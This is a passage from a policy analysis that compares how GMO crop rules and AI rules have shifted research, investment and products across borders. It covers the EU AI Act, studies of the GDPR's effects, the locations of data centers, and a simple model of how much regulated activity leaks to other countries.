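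Kenya and Nigeria are the most informative cases for Paarlberg's argument. Both had joined the Cartagena Protocol, and both relaxed their approach after the EU's highest court ruled the opposite way. If their governments had simply been following Europe, they would have waited. European influence may have been stronger in the early 2000s, when many African states were writing their first biosafety laws, and weaker once they had their own regulators. It may also be weaker for edited plants because they are hard to detect in shipments.

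Wheat may be an early beneficiary. In *Querían lograr un trigo con alto contenido de fibra* (2026), Origlia reports that the Chilean company Neocrop and the Argentine seed company Buck have raised $2.75 million for the last stage of developing a gene-edited wheat with more fiber. Unlike Monsanto's wheat, which mainly offered farmers easier weed control, this wheat offers a benefit to the people who eat it. Wisner thought such a benefit might change foreign buyers' minds. Even with a legal exemption, though, millers may choose not to buy the wheat.

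It is harder to say whether the early movers influenced the EU. The 2026 regulation came eleven years after Argentina's rule and is based on a similar idea. Seed companies and the Commission's 2021 study had pointed to development outside the EU, so foreign competition was part of the European debate.

But governments facing the same technology can reach similar answers independently. The EU also kept features of its own, such as labels on seed, which look more like a result of European bargaining than a copy of a foreign law. The EU acted after the others, but only the record of how officials drafted the regulation could show how much they borrowed.

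## What AI and data rules have done so far to where companies work and sell

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its first duties for developers of large models took effect a year later, so its record is short compared with more than thirty years of GMO rules. Europe's data protection law has applied since 2018, and economists have studied it closely. The industry was already concentrated in the United States when each law took effect.

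### Where the leading companies and data centers are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Training them takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which comes from chips that companies house in large data centers. The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of these sites from satellite images, permits and other evidence. At the end of November 2026, the five largest it knew of were all American. The table gives their compute in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip.

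| Data center | State | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Power capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Tennessee | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI and Oracle) | Texas | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | Indiana | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | Ohio | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Georgia | 769,000 | 636 MW |

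The five sites with the largest planned final size in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) are also American. The largest, a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin, should by 2028 have about 1.8 times the power capacity that Colossus 2 has now. The Chinese sites that have been measured are much smaller. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts a Huawei center in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the compute of Colossus 2.

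These data can't give a reliable share for Europe. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79%, and most of the sites in it are American. In May 2025, Epoch AI put about three-quarters of the performance of AI computing clusters in the United States and 15% in China, with only marginal shares in Germany and France. That dataset covered only 10–20% of the world total. Epoch AI also warned that a site's location does not show who uses it, because customers can rent chips remotely. For example, a start-up in Paris can train a model in Texas without moving any staff.

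Counts of models show a similar gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Epoch AI's list of "notable" models, selected for technical advances, historical significance or citations. The United States produced 50 in 2025, China 30, South Korea five and Europe two, one French and one British. The count probably understates the work scientists do in Europe. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, yet Google released 12 notable models and the United Kingdom was credited with only one. The count apparently assigns models to the country where an institution is based, and Syngenta's base was also a poor guide to where its scientists worked.

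Most of this concentration is older than any law written for AI. Of the 20 organizations with the largest number of notable models from 2014 to 2025, only the University of Oxford is European. Google, which leads that list with 191 models, bought DeepMind in 2014, when DeepMind was already one of Europe's most prominent AI companies. The Commission proposed the AI Act only in 2021, so the Act cannot have created the gap, though older European laws could have contributed to it.

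### Capital, electricity, customers and talent

The most visible difference is in private investment. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, including $218 billion in California, according to The Next Web (2026). China received $12.4 billion, not counting government money, and still produced 30 notable models, so the number of models is not proportional to private investment.

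American companies also own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five were large before the current AI boom, and Europe has no equivalent.

Electricity affects where these companies build. In the model behind Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, how quickly a site can get power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. Slow permits and grid connections are also a form of regulation, but they are unrelated to the AI Act.

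More data centers might not be enough. The European think tank interface argues that the Commission, in its plans for large AI computing centers, neglects demand and assumes that Europe is mainly held back by a shortage of compute. American and Chinese centers often have one or a few customers with enormous needs, and Europe would have to find similar customers.

Bradford, who described the Brussels effect, attributes Europe's lag in technology to five differences from the United States: a fragmented market, shallow capital markets, punitive bankruptcy laws, a less active immigration policy and rigid labor markets. She does not measure how much each contributes. The market's fragmentation is partly legal, because a company that expands across Europe faces different laws in each country. Regulation could therefore be holding European companies back even if she is right that the EU's digital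 laws are not the main cause.

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the last year. Arrivals might have risen if European rules were driving researchers there, but the figure covers arrivals from the whole world, and changes in American immigration policy could hide a European outflow.

### What the data protection law did

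The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how organizations collect, store and use personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The GDPR is both a market-access rule and a place-based rule. It applies to a company in Illinois that offers services to people in the EU, and to a company in Belgium even if all its customers are American. The Belgian company could avoid the law by moving to Illinois, but only because it has no customers in the EU.

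**Venture investment.** INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) summarizes the best-known study, by the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman. They compared investment deals in young technology companies in the EU, the United States and the rest of the world from January 2014 to April 2019. After GDPR enforcement began, the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. The fall was about 31% for companies that relied more on data and 34% for early-stage deals. The overall fall was largest in the first six months.

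Jia, Jin and Wagman report that deals with investors from outside the EU fell by 22.2% relative to the American trend, compared with 12.1% for deals with investors from the venture's own country. They suggest that foreign investors found it harder to judge how each national authority would enforce the law.

The comparison with the United States could exaggerate Europe's loss if some of the money moved there. Suppose each side starts with 100 deals and ten European ones move to America. Europe has lost 10% of its deals, but its total of 90 is now 18% below America's 110. The comparison with the rest of the world gave a similar result, which makes this less of a worry.

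*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter design, similar to the one Furman and colleagues used for stem-cell research. It compared data-heavy European industries with other European industries, then subtracted the same difference for the United States. Funding rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy industries. This is good evidence that the GDPR made American investors more cautious, but it does not show whether the companies they passed over moved, closed or found money elsewhere.

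**Apps.** *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2%. The GDPR covers apps anywhere if they process EU residents' data, so the researchers had trouble finding unaffected apps for comparison and relied mainly on the timing of these changes to link them to the law.

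Computer scientists at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had been clearing apps out of its store at the same time. In December 2017 Google announced new technical requirements for apps, and it had also begun to remove those without proper privacy policies. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in a single day almost two months before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, which was subject to the same law, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, much as it had before. The comparison is imperfect because Apple's apps earn more from users' payments and may depend less on personal data. Still, if the GDPR had removed a third of the apps from Google's store, it should have had a clearer effect on Apple's.

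The fall in new apps is harder to attribute to Google's clear-out. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total, which would be unlikely if Google had mainly blocked clones and other junk. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers and found that one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. Google's changes to its search and review systems may explain some of the rest of the fall.

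The study measures which apps were on sale, not where developers worked, so its findings are not evidence of relocation. A Californian app and a German one faced the same rules if they had European users.

**Data storage and computing.** *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant study for AI because it measures computing directly. It uses records from a large cloud provider, which rents out storage and processing, to compare about 37,000 firms that used its data centers only in Europe or only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American ones and used 15% less computation. The two groups had followed similar trends before the law.

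Demirer and colleagues calculate that the law made data about 22% more expensive to use. But data is a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6%. Data costs rose less for large firms than for small ones, a pattern also seen in GMO approvals.

The study left out companies that used data centers on both continents. Those companies were the best placed to shift data or operations across the Atlantic, so the study can't show how much of the computation lost in Europe moved abroad. The sample also covers ordinary businesses, such as manufacturers and retailers, in the years before chatbots. A 15% fall in their cloud use is weak evidence of where an AI laboratory would train a model.

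None of these studies measures frontier research, but they make it difficult to argue that Europe's digital rules have done no harm. They also offer little support for the Porter hypothesis, which would predict that European firms gained an advantage by adapting first. In *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, Meyers and de Streel (2026) write that lawmakers had hoped the GDPR would create a thriving European privacy technology industry, and that it did not. The companies and regulators that supported their project included Amazon and Microsoft, though the paper rejects general deregulation.

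### Whom the AI Act binds, and when

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Separate duties apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of where it is based or where it trained the model. The company must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

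Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that frontier models exceed. The developers must test these models for dangerous abilities, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, so it is mainly a market-access rule. OpenAI must comply to sell in France, and a French developer that moved to San Francisco would still have to comply to sell there.

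| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses |
| August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine their developers |
| August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems |

The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. The Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards companies needed were late. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, had also asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause. Any effect the high-risk rules have had so far must come from companies preparing for them.

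In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies that sign it get a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed. xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it is still bound by the law and still operates in Europe. The first list of signatories included no leading Chinese developer.

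Signing the code is weak evidence that a company changed its behavior. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published safety frameworks in 2023, well before the code existed, so they were already doing some of what they promised the Commission.

### Products that came late to Europe

Companies have held back several AI products from European users. Most of the documented cases involved laws other than the AI Act, though people often blame the Act.

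| Product | What happened | Main law involved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023 | Privacy |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, two months after its wide international launch | Privacy |
| Meta's AI assistant | Paused in June 2024, launched in March 2025 | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | US launch in October 2024, EU launch in April 2025 | Competition |
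| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | License of September 2024 excluded developers in the EU | Mainly privacy |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | US launch in December 2024, EU launch in February 2025 | No single law named |

All six cases began before August 2025, when the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, so no company was holding a product back to avoid breaching them. Expectations about the Act could still have made companies more cautious. Meta blamed the "unpredictable" European regulatory environment for its decision on Llama, but its open dispute at the time was with privacy regulators, over training models on Europeans' posts.

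Apple's delay concerned the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest technology companies open their systems to rivals. Apple said that opening its systems could compromise users' privacy and security. It was also fighting the law in other ways, and withholding a popular feature puts pressure on regulators, so its explanation deserves some caution.

European users lost months of access in most of these cases, and European developers who wanted to build on Llama's image models lost more. But the delays did not cause the engineers who made the products to move. The closest parallel in farming is a delay in approving imports of a genetically modified soybean.

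The delays also show how easily a software company can divide its market. Apple could turn a feature on in Ohio and leave it off in Germany, whereas a grain elevator can rarely keep two kinds of soybean apart. Bradford's condition for the Brussels effect that companies can't easily divide their products by market therefore holds less well for software, at least for features added after the model is trained.

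### Threats to leave, and what followed

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. The European Parliament was then considering new duties for large models. Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company announced an office in Dublin that September, opened others in Paris and Munich, and signed the EU's AI code of practice in 2025.

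The threat may still have had an effect, because the final law was lighter in some respects than the version Altman was criticizing, and a company that gets what it wants has no reason to carry out its threat. OpenAI's decision to stay is evidence that it could accept the Act as passed, but not of how it would have responded to the stricter draft.

A second case is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI warned that the bill would push engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that companies could not avoid the bill by moving, since it applied to any company doing business in the state. Governor Gavin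 Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, so neither claim was tested.

A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic supported the law, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their headquarters in San Francisco. California's AI companies raised $218 billion in 2025, which suggests that a year of debate about SB 53 did not deter investors. This is little evidence of how companies would have responded to SB 1047, which would have exposed developers to much greater legal risk.

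Several of the companies that use the five largest data centers have their headquarters in California, but none of those data centers is there. The companies had placed their computing away from their offices before SB 53, California's AI law, existed, so a new data center in Texas would not be a sign that companies were leaving to avoid the law.

### Actual moves

BASF's 2012 announcement listed jobs by town. No AI company has published a comparable account of moving a laboratory out of the EU because of the AI Act. The documented changes are more mixed and usually have commercial reasons.

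- **Arrivals.** Besides OpenAI's offices, Anthropic announced new ones in Paris and Munich in November 2025. Many of the jobs in such offices are in sales, policy and customer support. The AI scientist Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and set up a new company, AMI Labs, with its headquarters in Paris, which is a clearer gain for European research.
- **Research just outside the EU.** OpenAI and Anthropic both opened research offices in Zurich. Avoiding the AI Act would be a poor reason to choose Switzerland, because models developed there need to comply before they go on sale in the EU. Zurich already had a leading technical university and a large Google research center.
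- **A cancellation.** Aleph Alpha, once Germany's main hope for a frontier developer, turned away from building large general-purpose models in 2024 to help companies and governments use AI. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that a European language model was not enough of a business. That points to cost and competition more than to law.
- **Departures of founders.** Bradford writes that numerous European technology entrepreneurs have moved to the United States to start or expand companies. She gives no count, and this movement began long before the AI Act.

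It is harder to track where companies train AI models than where they have offices. Governments publish registers of GMO field trials but not of training runs, and contracts between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret. A European developer could move its training to rented chips in America without outsiders noticing. Few of the largest training runs can have left Europe, though, because few ever took place there.

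The AI Act may also discourage founders from starting companies in Europe. Such losses are hard to count because a founder who chooses San Francisco over Berlin at the outset has no European office to close or staff to dismiss, just as a trial that a plant breeder never plans doesn't appear in the register. The venture studies are the best available evidence of these losses, but they concern the GDPR. Nobody has yet published a comparable estimate for the AI Act, and it would be difficult to separate its effect from that of the AI investment boom in the United States.

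### The 2022 forecast of a Brussels effect for AI

In August 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Siegmann and Anderljung published a detailed forecast of how the AI Act would spread, based on the Commission's first proposal. They expected companies to sell some EU-compliant products worldwide and other governments to copy parts of the law. The record up to December 2026 allows only a partial test of these predictions.

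| What they expected | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies would follow EU rules worldwide for some high-risk products, such as medical devices and software for managing workers | Too early to test, because the duties have not started |
| The Act might gain specific rules for general-purpose models | Correct |
| Developers of those models might meet EU requirements by default | Partly supported. Most leading American developers signed the code, but several already had similar policies |
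| Other countries would adopt laws inspired by the EU's | Mixed. South Korea adopted a broad AI law with duties for "high-impact" systems. Japan chose a law that mainly promotes AI |
| China would be more likely than the United States to copy the EU | Doubtful. China wrote its own rules for generative AI before the EU finished the Act, and California adopted rules that overlap with the EU code |

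The first row matters most, because Siegmann and Anderljung thought a worldwide effect was particularly likely for large American companies with high-risk systems. They estimated that these systems made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. The 2026 amendment delays any test of their main prediction until at least December 2027. Companies could also use the extra time to design separate versions for Europe, which would weaken the predicted effect.

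Developers of general-purpose models have a stronger financial reason to follow a single worldwide standard than Apple's delayed features would suggest, because training a frontier model twice, once for Europe and once for everyone else, would be extremely expensive. If a European duty affects how a company trains or tests a model, customers in other countries get the result too. Duties that concern documents are easier to confine to Europe. A developer could give the Commission a detailed risk report and publish a shorter one, or none, for other users.

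California is the most interesting case of possible EU influence on another government. SB 53 and the European code both call for frontier developers to write down how they assess and control severe risks. In August 2025, OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies that had signed the European code as complying with California's requirements. This is close to the mechanism Siegmann and Anderljung described, in which a company that already follows EU rules prefers similar rules elsewhere. But California also drew on a report by its own expert group, and both texts drew on safety policies that American labs had written for themselves. Some of the influence may therefore have run from those labs to the EU.

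The GDPR is a more established example. Bradford reports that Meta, Google, Apple and Microsoft adopted it as their worldwide privacy standard. Demirer and colleagues cite a count of 157 countries with data privacy laws by early 2022, though many of those laws predated the GDPR. Meyers and de Streel accept that the Brussels effect has been real in digital markets, but find that Europe has often exported its rules there without producing globally competitive firms. In chemicals and green technology, by contrast, strict rules sometimes rewarded European companies for strengths they already had, but Europe had fewer such strengths in AI when it wrote the Act.

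## How far the GMO pattern applies to frontier AI and to a country regulating alone

The AI Act and California's laws are still too new to show whether strict AI rules drive research away, so people on both sides cite evidence from GMO crops. How far that evidence applies depends on why crop research moved, stopped or changed direction, and on whether the same causes are present in frontier AI.

| Question | GMO crops | Frontier AI | Effect on relocation of AI |
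|---|---|---|---|
| Must research happen near its market? | Field trials must, gene discovery need not | No | Likelier if a rule restricts training, less likely if it restricts sales |
| Can the key assets move? | Yes, a company can rent a field elsewhere next season | Data centers can't, but developers can rent chips abroad | Less likely for companies, likelier for training runs |
| Can a developer supply customers from abroad? | Grain yes, seed only after approval for cultivation | Yes, over the internet | Likelier |
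| Do consumers resist? | Strongly, in European food shops | Many worry about AI but use it | Less likely |
| How many developers are there? | A few large companies, many small firms and institutes | Very few at the top, many close behind | Could go either way |
| Can a rule reach foreign developers through sales? | Yes, through grain imports | Yes for paid services, poorly for free downloads | Less likely |

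A maize variety has to grow in the climate where farmers will plant it, so companies that gave up on selling to European farmers had little reason to keep trial plots in Europe. An AI model doesn't have to be developed where it will be sold, so a developer would gain nothing by moving its laboratory if the EU blocked the model's sale. But if a country restricted training, the developer could train elsewhere and sell the same model, which a breeder of maize for French farmers can't do.

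Trial plots are also cheaper to abandon than data centers, which come with buildings, grid connections and long power contracts. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. For now, that makes American rules hard to escape. But the capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, they will install more compute in the next year than in all earlier years together. A rule that lasted several years could therefore change where most compute is, even if no existing data center moved.

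AI is easy to supply from abroad, which makes relocation more attractive. When Europe refused to let farmers plant a GM crop, the farmers went without the seed. An AI developer that left Europe could keep serving European users without interruption, and European officials would lose the chance to inspect its laboratory.

Consumers have resisted AI less than they resisted GM food. European shoppers helped to close the market for GM food even where the law allowed it, partly because the crops offered them little benefit they could notice. People choose to use chatbots, including many who worry about AI. As long as they do, the European market is worth the cost of complying with European rules. A serious accident could turn them against AI, as food scares probably turned shoppers against GM food.

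Looking back on 2025, the newsletter Interconnects AI counted four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. Far more developers offered open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. A government can supervise four companies closely. But if one of four equal companies left, a quarter of the activity would go with it, although open-weight developers could replace some of that loss.

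In both industries, a regulator has influence over foreign developers because they want to sell in its market. Siegmann and Anderljung expect this influence to be strongest where a rule requires "early forking", a change to something basic at the start of development. The developer would then have to maintain two sets of technology to keep selling a non-compliant version elsewhere. A company that releases its model weights for free and earns nothing in Europe has much less to lose by ignoring European law.

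### Moving a company, a team or a training run

A warning that AI laboratories will leave could refer to companies, research teams or training runs. Each can move separately, and some can move more easily than others.

Companies are the hardest to move, at least from the United States. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a company trying to escape American control would need to take its chips, staff, money and model weights with it. The president can restrict chip exports and use an emergency-powers law to freeze assets and block transactions with foreigners, without asking Congress. Smugglers move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier company would have to move millions. If it left them behind, it would need new ones, and the US government could press manufacturers not to supply them.

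This argument is persuasive for a sudden departure that the government wants to stop, but less so for a company that keeps its American headquarters and builds its next few data centers in the Gulf. Redwood Research expects a backlash against gradual moves too, but recent American policy has encouraged exports of AI chips. Other governments can take little reassurance from the argument, since few of them have similar power over chips and banks.

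Research teams can move more easily, because researchers can use chips in another country. If Britain alone restricted frontier research, Google could shift projects from its London laboratory to California without hiring anyone new. Large seed companies had the same advantage over small ones because they already had sites abroad. Individual researchers can also quit and emigrate, though Redwood Research doubts that they could compete using what they remember, without the company's weights.

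Companies have already moved training runs abroad in response to a rule. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, so Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia while remaining based in China. According to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), they typically leased data centers that non-Chinese companies owned and ran, an arrangement that complied with American export controls.

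*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives the size of some of these deals. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Even if each B200 counts as three of the older H100s, these chips provide only about 3% of the compute at Colossus 2, the largest known data center. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 chips in Indonesia, enough to adapt an existing frontier model but far too few to train a new one. Much of the rented capacity in the region is under contract for five to seven years, so training that has moved there may not return soon.

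This is better evidence of relocation than anything in the European trial registers, because the same companies continued the same work in another country. But it doesn't show how developers respond to safety rules. The Chinese companies were looking for chips they couldn't buy at home, and they would probably put up with more inconvenience to get them than to avoid writing a risk report.

The American government has since extended its controls to activity abroad. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Overseas data centers that serve companies from China, Russia and some other countries must identify who is using the chips. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will need additional licenses. European GMO law had no equivalent, since the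 EU could refuse a crop from Iowa but could not regulate how an American company ran a trial there.

### How much of a rule's benefit survives leakage

Suppose a country removes an amount of risk H by stopping some activity at home. A share L of that activity, the leakage, reappears abroad, either because the same developer moves it or because a rival takes it up. There it is k times as risky as it was at home. The risk abroad rises by H × L × k, which leaves

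net risk reduction = H × (1 − L × k)

If H = 10, L = 0.4 and k = 1.5, the moved activity adds back 6 units of risk and the net reduction is 4. The net reduction falls to zero when L × k = 1, which at k = 1.5 means two-thirds of the activity has moved. Any further leakage makes the world riskier than if the country had done nothing. If the activity is no riskier abroad than at home, leakage can shrink the reduction but can't turn it into an increase.

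Nobody has measured L or k for AI. The value of k could be above 1 if the work moves to a company with poor security, or below 1 if a less capable developer takes it over or the new host has strict rules of its own.

The formula also treats all of H as the result of stopping activity, which fits a ban better than most AI rules. A duty to protect model weights from theft, for example, lowers risk while the developer stays where it is. Suppose 7 of the 10 units come from safer work at home and only 3 from work that stops. Leakage then applies only to those 3 units, and the net reduction is 7 + 3 × (1 − 0.6) = 8.2. A government worried about leakage therefore has a reason to prefer rules that developers can follow without cutting back their work.

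#### Harms that cross borders

The value of k also depends on whose risk we count. Most of what could go wrong in a crop trial, such as pollen reaching a neighbor's field or a wild relative, happens near the plot. Suppose a trial moves from Germany to Iowa and only 5% of the possible harm could reach Germany, perhaps through seed in a shipment. For Germans, k is then 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075, and the net reduction is 9.7 out of 10. Shifting the risk may be unfair to Iowa, but leakage hardly weakens the case for the rule in German politics.

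Distance gives much less protection against a dangerous AI model. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, attacked six versions of the Firefox browser. It used security fixes that had not yet reached users to identify the underlying flaws and build working attacks for about $1,000 per version. A German with an out-of-date browser is exposed to such an attack wherever the developer trained the model. For harms like this, k stays near 1.5 even when Germans count only their own risk, and the net reduction is 4.

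Other AI harms stay in the country where people use the system. When hiring software unfairly rejects people, it mostly harms those applying to employers that use it. A country can regulate this software on its own and keep most of the benefit, even if the developer moves abroad.

### How fast others could fill a gap

Relocation is only one source of leakage. If a country held back its own frontier developers, rivals elsewhere could catch up. The lag between the best closed models, which are American, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, roughly indicates how long that would take.

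*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Three earlier flagship models, Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, were 71, 130 and 95 days behind at release.

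Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index of general capability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the gap in cyberattack and defense skills at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

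If the United States stopped its companies from going further, Chinese developers might match today's best public models in three to ten months. Going beyond that level would probably take them longer than these lags suggest. A follower can see which methods worked for the leader and learn from the leader's published models, but it loses both advantages when the leader stops. Chinese developers also depend partly on rented American chips. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lead longer.

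Leakage therefore depends on how long a rule lasts. A delay of a few weeks to complete a safety test would give rivals little time to catch up, but a two-year national halt could give them the lead. The pace is slower for GMO crops, because developing and approving a new trait takes many years.

The calculation is different for the EU, which has no comparable lead to lose. If it stopped European companies from training frontier models, American and Chinese companies, which already train them, would fill the gap. L would be close to 1, but H would be close to zero because little frontier training takes place in Europe. To reduce the risk, the EU has to rely mostly on rules that reach foreign developers.

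### Three views of a country that acts alone

ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, argues that regulating Western companies helps China. It says the companies that pay billions in fines and compliance costs also invest in frontier models and build cloud infrastructure. In its view, weakening them would leave a gap in the market without creating strong European, Brazilian or Indian competitors.

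The vacuum argument holds only if the costs are large enough to change what the companies do. American AI companies attract so much private investment that a few billion dollars in fines would not obviously slow them down. The argument is stronger for a rule that forbids or delays a class of model, because companies can't make up for a ban or a delay by spending more.

Some in Washington hold a related view, that domestic regulation amounts to unilateral disarmament. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, accepts that heavy-handed rules can freeze a fast-moving field and protect established companies, but disputes that China is racing without restraint. China did write rules for generative AI before the EU finished the AI Act. Those rules may still do little about the dangers that worry American or European regulators, and k depends on those dangers. The article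 also treats Europe's shortage of frontier companies, made worse by scarce venture capital, as a sign of over-regulation. This is weak evidence, because the shortage predates any European law written for AI.

Others expect a large market or a host country to set the standard. Siegmann and Anderljung argued in 2022 that the European market could do this, and Meyers and de Streel agreed in 2026 that Europe has exported its digital rules, though without gaining strong companies. Redwood Research argues that if American developers can't leave, they can't credibly threaten to, and the United States, as their host country, could adopt strict rules without losing them. This argument eases the concern about relocation, but a company that can't leave can still fall behind its rivals.

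Governments seem to be settling on similar rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills with foreign laws up to June 2026 and finds that four measures for frontier developers recur. Similar rules reduce leakage because developers gain less by moving. But CSIS also finds that the strictest state bills failed and that the ones that passed mirror what the industry already does. A rule that requires little more than current practice has low leakage but also a low H.

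Some of the leading companies want coordinated limits. In September 2026, ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both thought AI development needed to slow down, but that putting this into practice was harder. In November, Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable their systems may become, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

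An agreement reduces leakage only among those who join it. One among four American companies would still leave out the Chinese developers a few months behind them. The GMO precedent is discouraging, because three of the world's four largest growers of GM crops stayed outside the Cartagena Protocol. However, if the United States and China fear each other's AI, they have more reason to want an AI agreement than Argentina had to want a biosafety treaty.

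*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) explains why some governments might prefer to stay out of common rules. A company that saves money by moving to a lightly regulated country can share the savings with that country, which encourages it to keep its rules light. The paper describes four possible results: separate national regimes, harmonized rules, one power imposing its rules on the rest, or a split into rival blocs. United Nations University warns that fragmented rules encourage developers to look for the lightest ones. It adds that a safety protocol from one major laboratory can change practice faster than a treaty that takes years to negotiate.

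### Designing a rule to limit leakage

A government acting alone can't choose how determined its rivals are, but it can choose what triggers its rules.

| Trigger or exemption | Expected leakage | How a developer could avoid the duty | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to users in the country | Low if the market is large | Leave the market | Models that a company uses only internally |
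| Training in the country | High | Rent chips abroad | Every model trained elsewhere |
| Amount of compute, with controls that follow the chips | Low while one country controls the supply | Split up the training, hide behind another company, use other chips | Dangerous models that need little compute |
| Sale, with research exempt | Very low for research | Delay the release and keep using the model | Theft, accidents and misuse before release |

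How much activity a rule pushes abroad can matter more than how strict the rule is. Suppose a rule on training removes 10 units of risk at home, but 60% of the activity leaks and k is 1.5. The net reduction is 10 × (1 − 0.6 × 1.5) = 1 unit. A milder rule on sales that removes 6 units with 10% leakage achieves a net reduction of 6 × (1 − 0.1 × 1.5) = 5.1 units. These numbers are invented, but the Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers shows that training can move abroad while the company stays at home.

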